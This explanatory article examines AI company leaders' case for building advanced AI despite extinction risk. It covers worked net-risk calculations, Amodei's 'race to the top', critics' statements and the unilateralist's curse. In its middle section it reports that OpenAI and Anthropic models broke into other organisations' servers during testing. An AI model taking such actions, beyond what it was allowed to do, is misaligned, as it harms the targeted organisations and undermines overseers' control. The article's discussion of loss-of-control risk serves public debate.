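# Unilateral decisions to accept AI risk in order to reduce other risks to humanity

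## The decision at issue and who is making it

A unilateral decision to accept AI risk is a decision by one actor, such as a company or a government, to build more powerful AI because it believes this makes humanity safer overall. The actor may believe that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world away from people, but also that it would protect humanity from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters. If the actor thinks the protection outweighs the danger, continuing to build it will seem like the responsible choice. But the decision puts everyone at risk, and almost no one has a say in it.

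The argument is older than the companies that now act on it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that gamble anyway. Once it exists, it could remove other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology in the hands of armies or terrorists. Humanity may never face the nanotechnology danger if superintelligence comes first, but will have to survive both if nanotechnology comes first. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, though "with great care". This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that humanity will have to take the gamble anyway. Someone who thinks that governments could prevent superintelligence indefinitely, or that the gamble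 gets much safer with time, can reject it.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind people's opinions on AI risk, found five speakers making six versions of the same argument. The speakers listed nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change as threats, and concluded that AI is more likely to save humanity from destroying itself than to destroy it.

Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. This excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which could do only one thing, and corporations, which are too loosely organized to count as single minds. From here on, the term means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

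An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. So a future in which people survive but machines permanently run the world can count as an existential catastrophe. A net-risk judgement is a judgement on whether building more powerful AI lowers or raises total existential risk, counting both the AI risk it adds and the other risks it removes.

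A frontier developer is a company or state body able to build the most capable AI systems of its time. *California SB 53* (2025) legally defines the term as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It also defines "catastrophic risk", but at a much lower level than existential risk, as a material contribution to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, but they still decide whether to proceed.

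### Who chooses, and who bears the result

The heads of the leading AI companies accepted years ago that the danger is serious. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement signed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, among others. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement does not include a probability of extinction or a position on whether anyone should stop building AI, which is presumably why so many people could sign it. Pandemics and nuclear war are also the standard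 examples of risks that advanced AI might protect humanity from.

A company faces this choice again with every large training run and every release. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls this a substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Several organisations can therefore go ahead even if one holds back.

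Individual researchers also make this decision, since companies cannot build these systems without them. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, but that he believed it was trying its best. He has stayed at the company, although he and Coxon seem to have had much the same view of the danger.

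States can build frontier AI themselves, speed up their companies' work or forbid it. That same week the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause, saying that China would not pause and that if it pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that President Trump said he had no concerns about AI extinction, while the European Union called for global rules. Trump's position hardly needs a net-risk judgement, because someone who sees no extinction risk has nothing to weigh. Bessent was weighing one danger against another, but the danger he feared from a pause was a Chinese lead, which is not obviously an existential risk in the sense defined above.

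The result affects everyone, including people with no say in the decision. A farmer in a country with no AI industry would die in an AI-caused extinction just as an Anthropic shareholder would, but has no vote in California, no board seat at an AI company and no labour to withhold from one.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate the judgement. Suppose that over some period all other existential risks total 10 percent, so that humanity's chance of survival without more powerful AI is 0.90. Suppose also that AI, if it goes well, would cut those other risks to 5 percent. If the AI is built, humanity's overall chance of survival is its chance of surviving the AI multiplied by 0.95, its chance of then surviving the remaining risks.

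| Added AI risk | Chance of surviving AI | Chance of surviving the other risks | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new AI | not applicable | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 5.3% | 0.947 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 8% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Building AI raises humanity's chance of survival by about two percentage points if the added AI risk is 3 percent, but lowers it by nearly three points if the risk is 8 percent. The break-even AI risk, where the gain and loss cancel, is 1 − 0.90/0.95 here, or about 5.3 percent. Two people can care equally about the outcome and agree on the arithmetic, the other risks and how much AI would help with them, yet reach opposite decisions because one puts the added AI risk at 3 percent and the other at 8.

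The break-even AI risk also depends on how much AI would reduce the other risks. If AI would cut them only from 10 percent to 8, the break-even drops to about 2.2 percent. If AI would remove them altogether, the break-even rises to 10 percent. It can't go higher, because reducing the other risks can't justify an AI risk greater than their total.

That ceiling is a problem for the argument because many published estimates of AI risk are not small. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (Stephen McAleese, 2022) cites two expert surveys that put the chance of an extremely bad or existential outcome at 5 percent and 18 percent. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for this century was about 10 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance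 to an outcome as bad as extinction, given AI that outperforms humans at every task. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent. These estimates answer somewhat different questions over different periods, and they cover the danger from AI as a whole, which may be much larger than the part that one more developer adds. Still, on the invented numbers, a reader who used the 5 percent figure would just barely choose to build (0.9025 against 0.90), while one who used Irving's figure would decide against it by a wide margin.

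In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating the AI risk as a fixed number. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that developers and governments can make the risks very small with the right choices. His objection is a fair one to raise against the table, because the percentage in its left-hand column should describe a particular developer building in a particular way, and a careful developer may deserve a lower figure than a careless one. But there is still disagreement about how long it would take to make AI safe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project commends Amodei for publishing his reasoning but disagrees with his timeline. Lifland and his colleagues think very small risk requires many years of slowdown, so they want a pause in AI research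 and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at a deal with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

The table also leaves out timing. It compares building AI during the period with not building it, but a developer could also wait and build it later. McAleese separates dangers that build up with every year of exposure, such as nuclear war or asteroid strikes, from a danger concentrated in a single event, such as the arrival of the first superintelligence. Waiting lets the yearly dangers accumulate but gives researchers time to reduce the one-off danger. He guesses, and calls the guess very uncertain, that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On those figures, waiting is the better choice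 as long as a year's delay adds less than a percentage point of other risk. Natural disasters add about 0.0001 of a percentage point a year, so they give no reason to hurry.

Other human-made dangers are the serious reason to accept AI risk. If the period in the invented example is fifty years and the risks are spread evenly over it, each year without AI's protection adds roughly a tenth of a percentage point of risk. Waiting would still reduce total risk if safety research lowers AI risk by one point a year, as McAleese estimates, but would increase it if research lowers AI risk by only a twentieth of a point a year. So a developer who honestly estimates AI risk at 3 percent has a case for building AI at some stage, but still has to show why building it now is better than building it in five years.

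People also disagree about what to count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people already alive and deliberately leaves future generations for later work. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it cures ageing and holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it then raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone at once, so the break-even risk is about 97 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but it concerns life expectancy and doesn't support a claim that AI lowers existential risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs economic growth against existential risk from the standpoint of a benevolent planner, who may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if nobody can reduce the extinction risk to zero.

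### Three separate questions

A decision to accept AI risk in order to reduce other risks raises three questions: whether the estimate of the risks is right, whether the way of deciding makes error more likely, and whether the decider has the standing to decide. People often argue about all three at once, but answering one does not answer the others. A company could estimate the probabilities correctly and still have no right to impose the risk on the world. An elected parliament might have that right but badly misjudge the probabilities.

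Joseph Rotblat's case shows how hard the estimate can be for a thoughtful and well-meaning person. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that a German bomb was the greater danger and confided in colleagues. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), this set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Rotblat could at least check his estimate against events, which nobody will be able to do with an estimate of extinction risk if humanity goes extinct.

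When any one of several developers can go ahead alone, the decision can go wrong even if none of them is biased, because the developer with the most optimistic estimate tends to decide for all of them. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. This is a better comparison than Russian roulette if the other dangers are as grave as he thinks. But a surgeon asks the patient first, and AI developers have no comparable consent from the public. In November 2025, CBS interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one," Amodei replied. "Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He had already told Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions.

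## What AI company leaders say about AI and other risks

AI company leaders who defend building powerful AI also say that it is dangerous. In January 2026, Amodei published an essay of nearly 20,000 words on the risks and wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023 (The Irish Times, *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief*, 2026). In June, he compared current models to airplanes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and said that they might soon be more like weaponizable nuclear material, a threat to humanity as a whole. At the end of November, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026).

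Dario Amodei and Sam Altman are both still building AI, and both gave their reasons in several statements during 2026. Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan for slowing down, but neither act explains why Hassabis or Musk builds AI. The reasons below are therefore Amodei's and Altman's, and Hassabis, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg may not share them.

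### Four reasons for building

Amodei and Altman both begin with the good AI could do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects AI to let people do far more than steam engines or electricity did. In November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they cite scientific discovery, new businesses, treatments for disease and national security.

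These reasons are serious, but they aren't about existential risk. A cure for cancer would save millions of lives a year, but humanity will not go extinct without one. Someone can still accept a risk of extinction to get cures, as in Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation, but they are trading some of humanity's safety for a benefit.

Amodei also argues that somebody worse would build AI otherwise. In September he wrote that not building it would either deprive humanity of the benefits or place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In his June essay, he describes how a government could entrench its power with a fully automated drone army, which could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would be more likely to refuse. That would be an existential catastrophe only if the tyranny were permanent and covered most of the world, which is possible but goes further than his example.

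Altman and Brockman worry more about power becoming concentrated in a few hands, and they write that commercial competition helps prevent this. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes a future with widely distributed power as safer. By that reasoning, a second or third frontier developer can make the world safer even if it is no more careful than the first.

Bostrom's 2003 argument that superintelligence could protect humanity from other existential dangers hardly appears in these statements. The closest Amodei's June essay comes to it is a remark that faster biomedical progress may help defend against biological attack, and may improve mental health and so stabilise society. But he offers this as a way to reduce AI's own risks. In November he added that carefully built AI would be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Altman and Brockman mention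 defence against cyber threats, but neither claims in these passages that AI would prevent a nuclear war.

If AI only reduces risks that AI itself created, those reductions can't justify accepting any added risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the risk of an engineered pandemic from 1 percent to 3 percent by helping terrorists, then lowers it to 2 percent by speeding up vaccines. A developer who counts the fall from 3 to 2 percent as a benefit also has to count the rise from 1 to 3 percent as a harm, which leaves the risk 1 percentage point higher than it started. Reducing risks created by AI can still be a good reason for a careful developer to build defences if other people are going to build the dangerous systems anyway.

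Amodei's remaining reason is that a careful developer lowers the risk for the whole industry. In November he wrote that Anthropic, if it worked in the right way, could make AI less dangerous overall than it would be without the company. He counts loss of control over AI among those dangers, so this is a claim about existential risk. It is the only one of the four claims that is plainly about existential risk as he and Altman put them. The claim about authoritarian states could also be about existential risk if it included a premise about how long and how far their rule would extend.

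In these arguments, neither man gives figures for both the risk he would accept and the benefit he expects. Amodei's numbers, such as the five to ten years for cures and the "extra year or two" in which he thinks researchers could greatly reduce the danger, aren't probabilities of catastrophe. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a television interview from September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. According to its author, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long criticized the companies, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". That could mean 3 percent or 8, which led to opposite decisions in the worked example above.

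Altman and Brockman would rather go without superintelligence than give up human control of the future to get it, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). They also concede that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Their preference rules out knowingly giving up control in exchange for cures. But developers face a chance of losing control, never a certainty, and this preference doesn't determine how large a chance is acceptable.

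### Amodei's argument, step by step

In his essays of September and November 2026, Amodei connects these reasons into one argument. He starts by claiming that the danger of AI depends on how people build it. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei concludes that people can make the risks very small, though never zero, if they make the right choices.

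Almost everyone can accept that choices affect the risk, but it is much harder to show that the choices open to a company in 2026 can make it *very small*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains that Amodei asserts this second claim more than he argues for it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls the habit the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays. Lifland adds that America's lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary, so no American company or government is likely to gain enough time without an international agreement.

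Comparing developers who took different amounts of care over similarly capable models would provide good evidence for this step. The incidents of summer 2026 allow a limited comparison. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI revealed its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, and that days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three organisations during testing. Amodei says that the incidents elsewhere, including Anthropic's, were less severe than OpenAI's. If so, that fits the idea that care helps, but Anthropic, which presents itself as careful, still had an incident, and there are too few incidents to tell whether the difference came from care or luck.

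Even a good comparison would concern today's models, while the existential danger comes mostly from much more capable ones. Amodei has made a similar point about 2023, saying that slowing down then to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because models could not yet plan or deceive to any significant degree. He now regards current models as an almost endless source of insight. Even if they are, a superintelligence could differ from them as much as they differ from the models of 2023. The most useful test would therefore be whether researchers can predict, before training, how a more capable model will misbehave, and whether their methods still work on it.

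Amodei also claims that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The first reason is an argument against a pause in democratic countries alone. It has less force against a pause that China also observes, unless China could cheat undetected. Whether such a pause is feasible depends on what governments will sign and what inspectors can verify, and the most direct way to find out is to try to negotiate one. Lifland wants the United States to pause first and to resume development only if such talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then to proceed as slowly as it can without losing to China.

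Even if a worldwide pause is infeasible, one company, such as Anthropic, could stop tomorrow. Amodei responds to this in the next part of his argument, which he calls the "race to the top".

The race to the top relies on commercial pressure to make companies copy each other's safety practices. Once one company publishes a safety technique, others can use it for free. Talented people prefer to work for companies with responsible practices, so rivals have to match those practices to recruit them. Published analyses of risk also help the public oversee all the companies. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he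 admits there is a tension, because a leading company has more influence on others' practices but also accelerates the field.

Suppose, again using invented numbers, that AI built by everyone else carries a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe. Anthropic's example makes the others careful enough to cut this to 8 percent, while its own models add a separate 1 percent risk. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.92 × 0.99, or about 0.911, compared with 0.90 without Anthropic. But if Anthropic's presence also makes everyone hurry, and this adds another separate risk of more than about 1.2 percent, the world would be safer without the company.

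This calculation leaves out pandemics and nuclear war, so a company could use it to defend its own existence even if it accepted that AI does nothing against other dangers. The break-even AI risk in the first worked example was so low because the alternative was no new AI. Here the alternative is AI built by other people, and the careful company claims that it reduces AI risk. This defense depends entirely on what the others would have done without the company.

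Testing the race to the top would therefore require knowing which practices Anthropic adopted first, whether rivals copied them, and whether they would have adopted them anyway. It would also require an estimate of how much sooner those rivals trained their models because Anthropic was competing with them. Amodei's hiring story is first-hand and believable, but it shows interest in a practice rather than adoption, and he is describing the success of his own strategy. Embedded evaluators are a better example for his case. These are outside experts with employee-like access who check a company's safety practices. Anthropic committed to accepting them in September, and a White House accord later advocated similar steps across the industry, but the order of events can't show that Anthropic's example caused the accord.

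In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that increasingly capable models require. If rivals copy a leader's good practices, they can presumably copy its retreats too. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also thinks its policies always gave too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the ordinary errors and misuse of chatbots, so her criticism is not that Anthropic underestimates extinction risk.

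Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Read literally, this is a weak condition, because a developer who sees only a one in five chance of building AI safely still believes that it is possible. Amodei probably means something stricter, and Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run is some evidence that it will slow down at its own expense, though a delay of weeks costs much less than a stop. But nobody outside the company can check the promise unless Anthropic names in advance the test results that would trigger a stop and the people who would judge them. The dropped commitments came closer to doing that. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defends dropping them as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful while tests for dangerous behaviour are still crude, but it also leaves the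 decision to stop with the people who most want to continue.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

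Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, added that more senior employees there are generally more worried. Outside the company, Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei and others, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

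Coxon left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. That makes his warning hard to explain as marketing, which is how skeptics often treat such warnings, since they imply that the product is powerful. His testimony is good evidence that the fear inside the companies is real, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to build AI, because a frightened executive may sincerely think that not building it would be worse. His charge about priorities is more damaging to Amodei's argument, which depends on the developer being careful.

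Anthropic answered that it had always been open about "unprecedented risks" as well as benefits and that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Both statements can be true without answering Coxon's point, because even the strongest safeguards may still be far too weak for superintelligence. Hubinger said in his reply to Coxon that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Amodei said in the September interview that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic, but according to Soares, Coxon disavowed this almost immediately.

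Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, objected that Coxon never says what anyone should do about the danger. A person can recognise a reckless gamble without having a better plan, but judging net risk requires comparing options, and "stop" is incomplete as an option unless it specifies who stops and what the others do. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* answers, as many in the industry would, that a company that stops alone leaves frontier development to those who worry least about the risks. That reasoning applies to companies, whereas one researcher's departure slows the field very little, so Coxon could reject it for himself without showing that Anthropic should close.

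### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a broader attack on Anthropic, on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The statement says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, and concludes that it is not a safe AI company. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Geoffrey Irving, whose 50 percent estimate of extinction appeared above. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

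Such a mixed group can't be endorsing one estimate of AI risk, since Verdon and Irving presumably disagree about nearly everything in the worked examples. Their shared concern is closer to a worry about power. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, describing it as the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This danger is central to a private net-risk judgement, because Amodei's argument gives a safety-minded company a reason to want to lead. His defence would be that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. But Anthropic had commented earlier in the autumn that "you can't do safety from second place".

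The Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning about it, dropping its commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Amodei had answered very similar charges in October, when the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine complaints. Mowshowitz published the exchange. Calvin pointed to deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a figure of 26 percent for the share of AI development tasks that Claude, Anthropic's model, now leads. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down.

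That reply is only partly convincing. A company can't undo its contracts as soon as its leader changes his mind. But in September Amodei named AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as one of his two main reasons for slowing down, so it is hard to treat the spending as ordinary. On lobbying, Calvin cited a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, and a letter to Congress attributing Claude's break-ins to misconfiguration, an explanation Anthropic later walked back. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled both better. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

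Even if all the signatories' charges are right, they don't refute the race to the top. The signatories judge that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company", while Amodei claims that the world is safer with Anthropic than without it. An unsafe company could still make its rivals somewhat less dangerous. Soares, who also signed, offers an argument on Amodei's own terms. He isn't sure what is right for someone who can't stop the race but could run it more safely, but he insists that anyone who takes this on has an even greater duty to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that force the choice. Amodei can point to his proposals for laws and for talks with China, but he also calls a pause undesirable, so it is fair to question whether he is doing everything in his power.

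### Commercial interest

Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Before the sale, Karpf observed that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning the race, and argued that the industry's leaders should not set its pace. According to Quartz, Amodei had described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap" in his January essay.

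None of this makes his argument false. If Anthropic lowers the risk from everyone else's AI, it does so whether or not its shareholders get rich. But the conclusion that a safety-minded company should be at the frontier is also the most profitable one it could have reached, and people are bad at noticing when they haven't scrutinized a convenient belief enough. Bias is most likely in the estimates that outsiders can't check, such as how much the company's presence speeds up its rivals and how large a risk "very small" means.

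Anthropic's costly actions are some evidence on the other side. Amodei's own list includes strict safeguards against biological misuse, a delayed model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these came at substantial cost, although he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of these actions. They show that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but not that its estimate of the remaining risk is right. Amodei doesn't ask the public to take that estimate on trust. He told Calvin that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism "basically every day".

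## The unilateralist's curse: why the most optimistic estimate decides

Developers with no money at stake could still accept too much AI risk because of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with an invented case in which any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could lower the Earth's average temperature by releasing sulfate particles. Each nation considers separately whether this would be good for the world, and nineteen decide that it would not. The twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, and the temperature falls by almost 1 degree for everybody. If the nineteen were right, the twentieth made an honest mistake about a hard question. With twenty nations each judging it separately, it was quite likely that at least one would get it wrong.

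This is a unilateralist situation, in which any member of a group, acting alone, can bring about or block an outcome that affects them all. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for harmful initiatives to go ahead too often when any one of several well-meaning but fallible decision-makers can start them.

### The model

Let V* be the true net value of the initiative to the world. Each of N actors has only an estimate of V*, which equals V* plus a random error. The errors are independent of one another. All the actors want the common good, and each goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero. The initiative happens if at least one actor goes ahead.

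Suppose V* is −1. An actor will think the initiative is good only if the error in its estimate is greater than +1, which lifts the estimate above zero. For any negative V*, the error has to be greater than −V*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. Each actor then correctly holds back with probability F(−V*) and wrongly goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V*).

The world avoids the bad initiative only if every actor holds back. Since the errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, or F(−V*)^N. In every other case at least one actor goes ahead, so:

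P(someone acts) = 1 − F(−V*)^N

To get numbers from this, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of errors then lie between −1 and +1. The probability that an error is no greater than 1 is 0.8413, from the table in NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*. For an initiative with a true value of −1, the results are:

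| Number of actors | Chance that all hold back | Chance that someone acts | Average value of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | −1.00 |
| 2 | 70.8% | 29.2% | −0.44 |
| 4 | 50.1% | 49.9% | +0.03 |
| 5 | 42.2% | 57.8% | +0.16 |
| 10 | 17.8% | 82.2% | +0.54 |
| 20 | 3.2% | 96.8% | +0.87 |

A single actor gets this decision wrong about one time in six. With four equally reliable actors, there is about an even chance that at least one gets it wrong, and with twenty it is almost certain. If the sulfate plan had a true value of −1, one nation would very likely have tried it even though the other nineteen were sensible.

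*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves that the probability keeps rising towards 100 percent as the number of actors grows, unless the initiative is so bad that no possible error could make it look good. The proof doesn't depend on the bell curve.

The probability also depends on how bad the initiative is compared with the size of a typical error. With five actors, somebody goes ahead 84.2 percent of the time if V* is −0.5, but 10.9 percent if V* is −2. The average loss is the harm multiplied by the probability that somebody causes it, and for five actors it is greatest when V* is close to −1. Plans in that range are bad enough to do significant damage but close enough to zero that a competent judge could approve them.

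Better information therefore makes a harmful initiative much less likely to go ahead. If the five actors halved their errors, an initiative with a true value of −1 would be two standard deviations below zero instead of one, and the chance that someone acts would fall from 57.8 percent to 10.9 percent. But errors are likely to stay large when nobody can measure what they are estimating, as with the risk of human extinction from AI.

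The freedom to act alone is an advantage when an initiative is good. If V* is +1, a single actor wrongly holds back 15.9 percent of the time, but all five hold back only about once in 10,000 times. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes an AI example in which a single state works out how to align AI and shares the method, and other states are likely to adopt it. The first state doesn't need the others' agreement to share it.

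The curse is worst when nobody can undo the initiative. Reversible mistakes still waste resources, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that the damage may be done before anyone notices. Actors who disagree could also waste effort by repeatedly reversing each other's actions.

### Why nobody has to be biased or selfish

The actors' errors average zero in the model, and each of them acts only if it believes the world will benefit. The curse therefore arises even when nobody is selfish or biased towards optimism, so replacing greedy company directors with public-spirited ones would not remove it.

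The bias arises because somebody acts whenever the highest estimate is above zero, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. On average, it exceeds the true value by about 1.16 standard deviations with five judges, 1.54 with ten, and 1.87 with twenty. This excess explains the last column of the table. If an initiative has a true value of −1, the most optimistic of twenty judges will value it at +0.87 on average.

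Caution does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose every judge tends to undervalue initiatives by half a standard deviation. At least one of five such judges would still go ahead with an initiative worth −1 about 29 percent of the time, and at least one of twenty would do so about 75 percent of the time. In their 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues note that pessimism might happen to cancel the curse for a group of a certain size, but they think this may be rare.

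People who go ahead also tend to have overestimated the initiative's value. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a study of AI systems that test changes to themselves and keep the ones that measure best, gives a figure for this effect. When a single judge assesses an initiative with a true value of −1, the judge's errors average zero across all assessments but about 1.53 across those that lead the judge to go ahead. In those cases, the judge values the initiative at about +0.53 on average. Anyone who asks only the people who went ahead will therefore hear sincere estimates that are, on average, far too high.

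In the model above, the most optimistic actor decides even if none of the actors fear or distrust each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the name "unilateralist's curse" for something else, an incentive to race against rivals who seem less careful.

### The winner's curse in auctions

Economists had studied a very similar problem in auctions for decades. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces it to a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. They wanted to understand why oil companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, where oil seemed plentiful.

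Suppose the rights to a piece of seabed are worth the same to every company, and each company bases its bid on its own experts' estimate of that value. Even if the estimates are right on average, some will be too high and some too low. The company with the highest estimate will tend to make the highest bid, win the auction and pay too much. The engineers suggested that a company should worry much more about having won against fifty others than against two or three.

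An experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson shows the effect. They held 48 auctions in which business students bid for jars of coins or of objects such as paper clips, each jar worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, so they were too pessimistic on average. Yet the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of about $2. The highest bidder won, and in a classroom full of bidders, somebody had usually bid too much.

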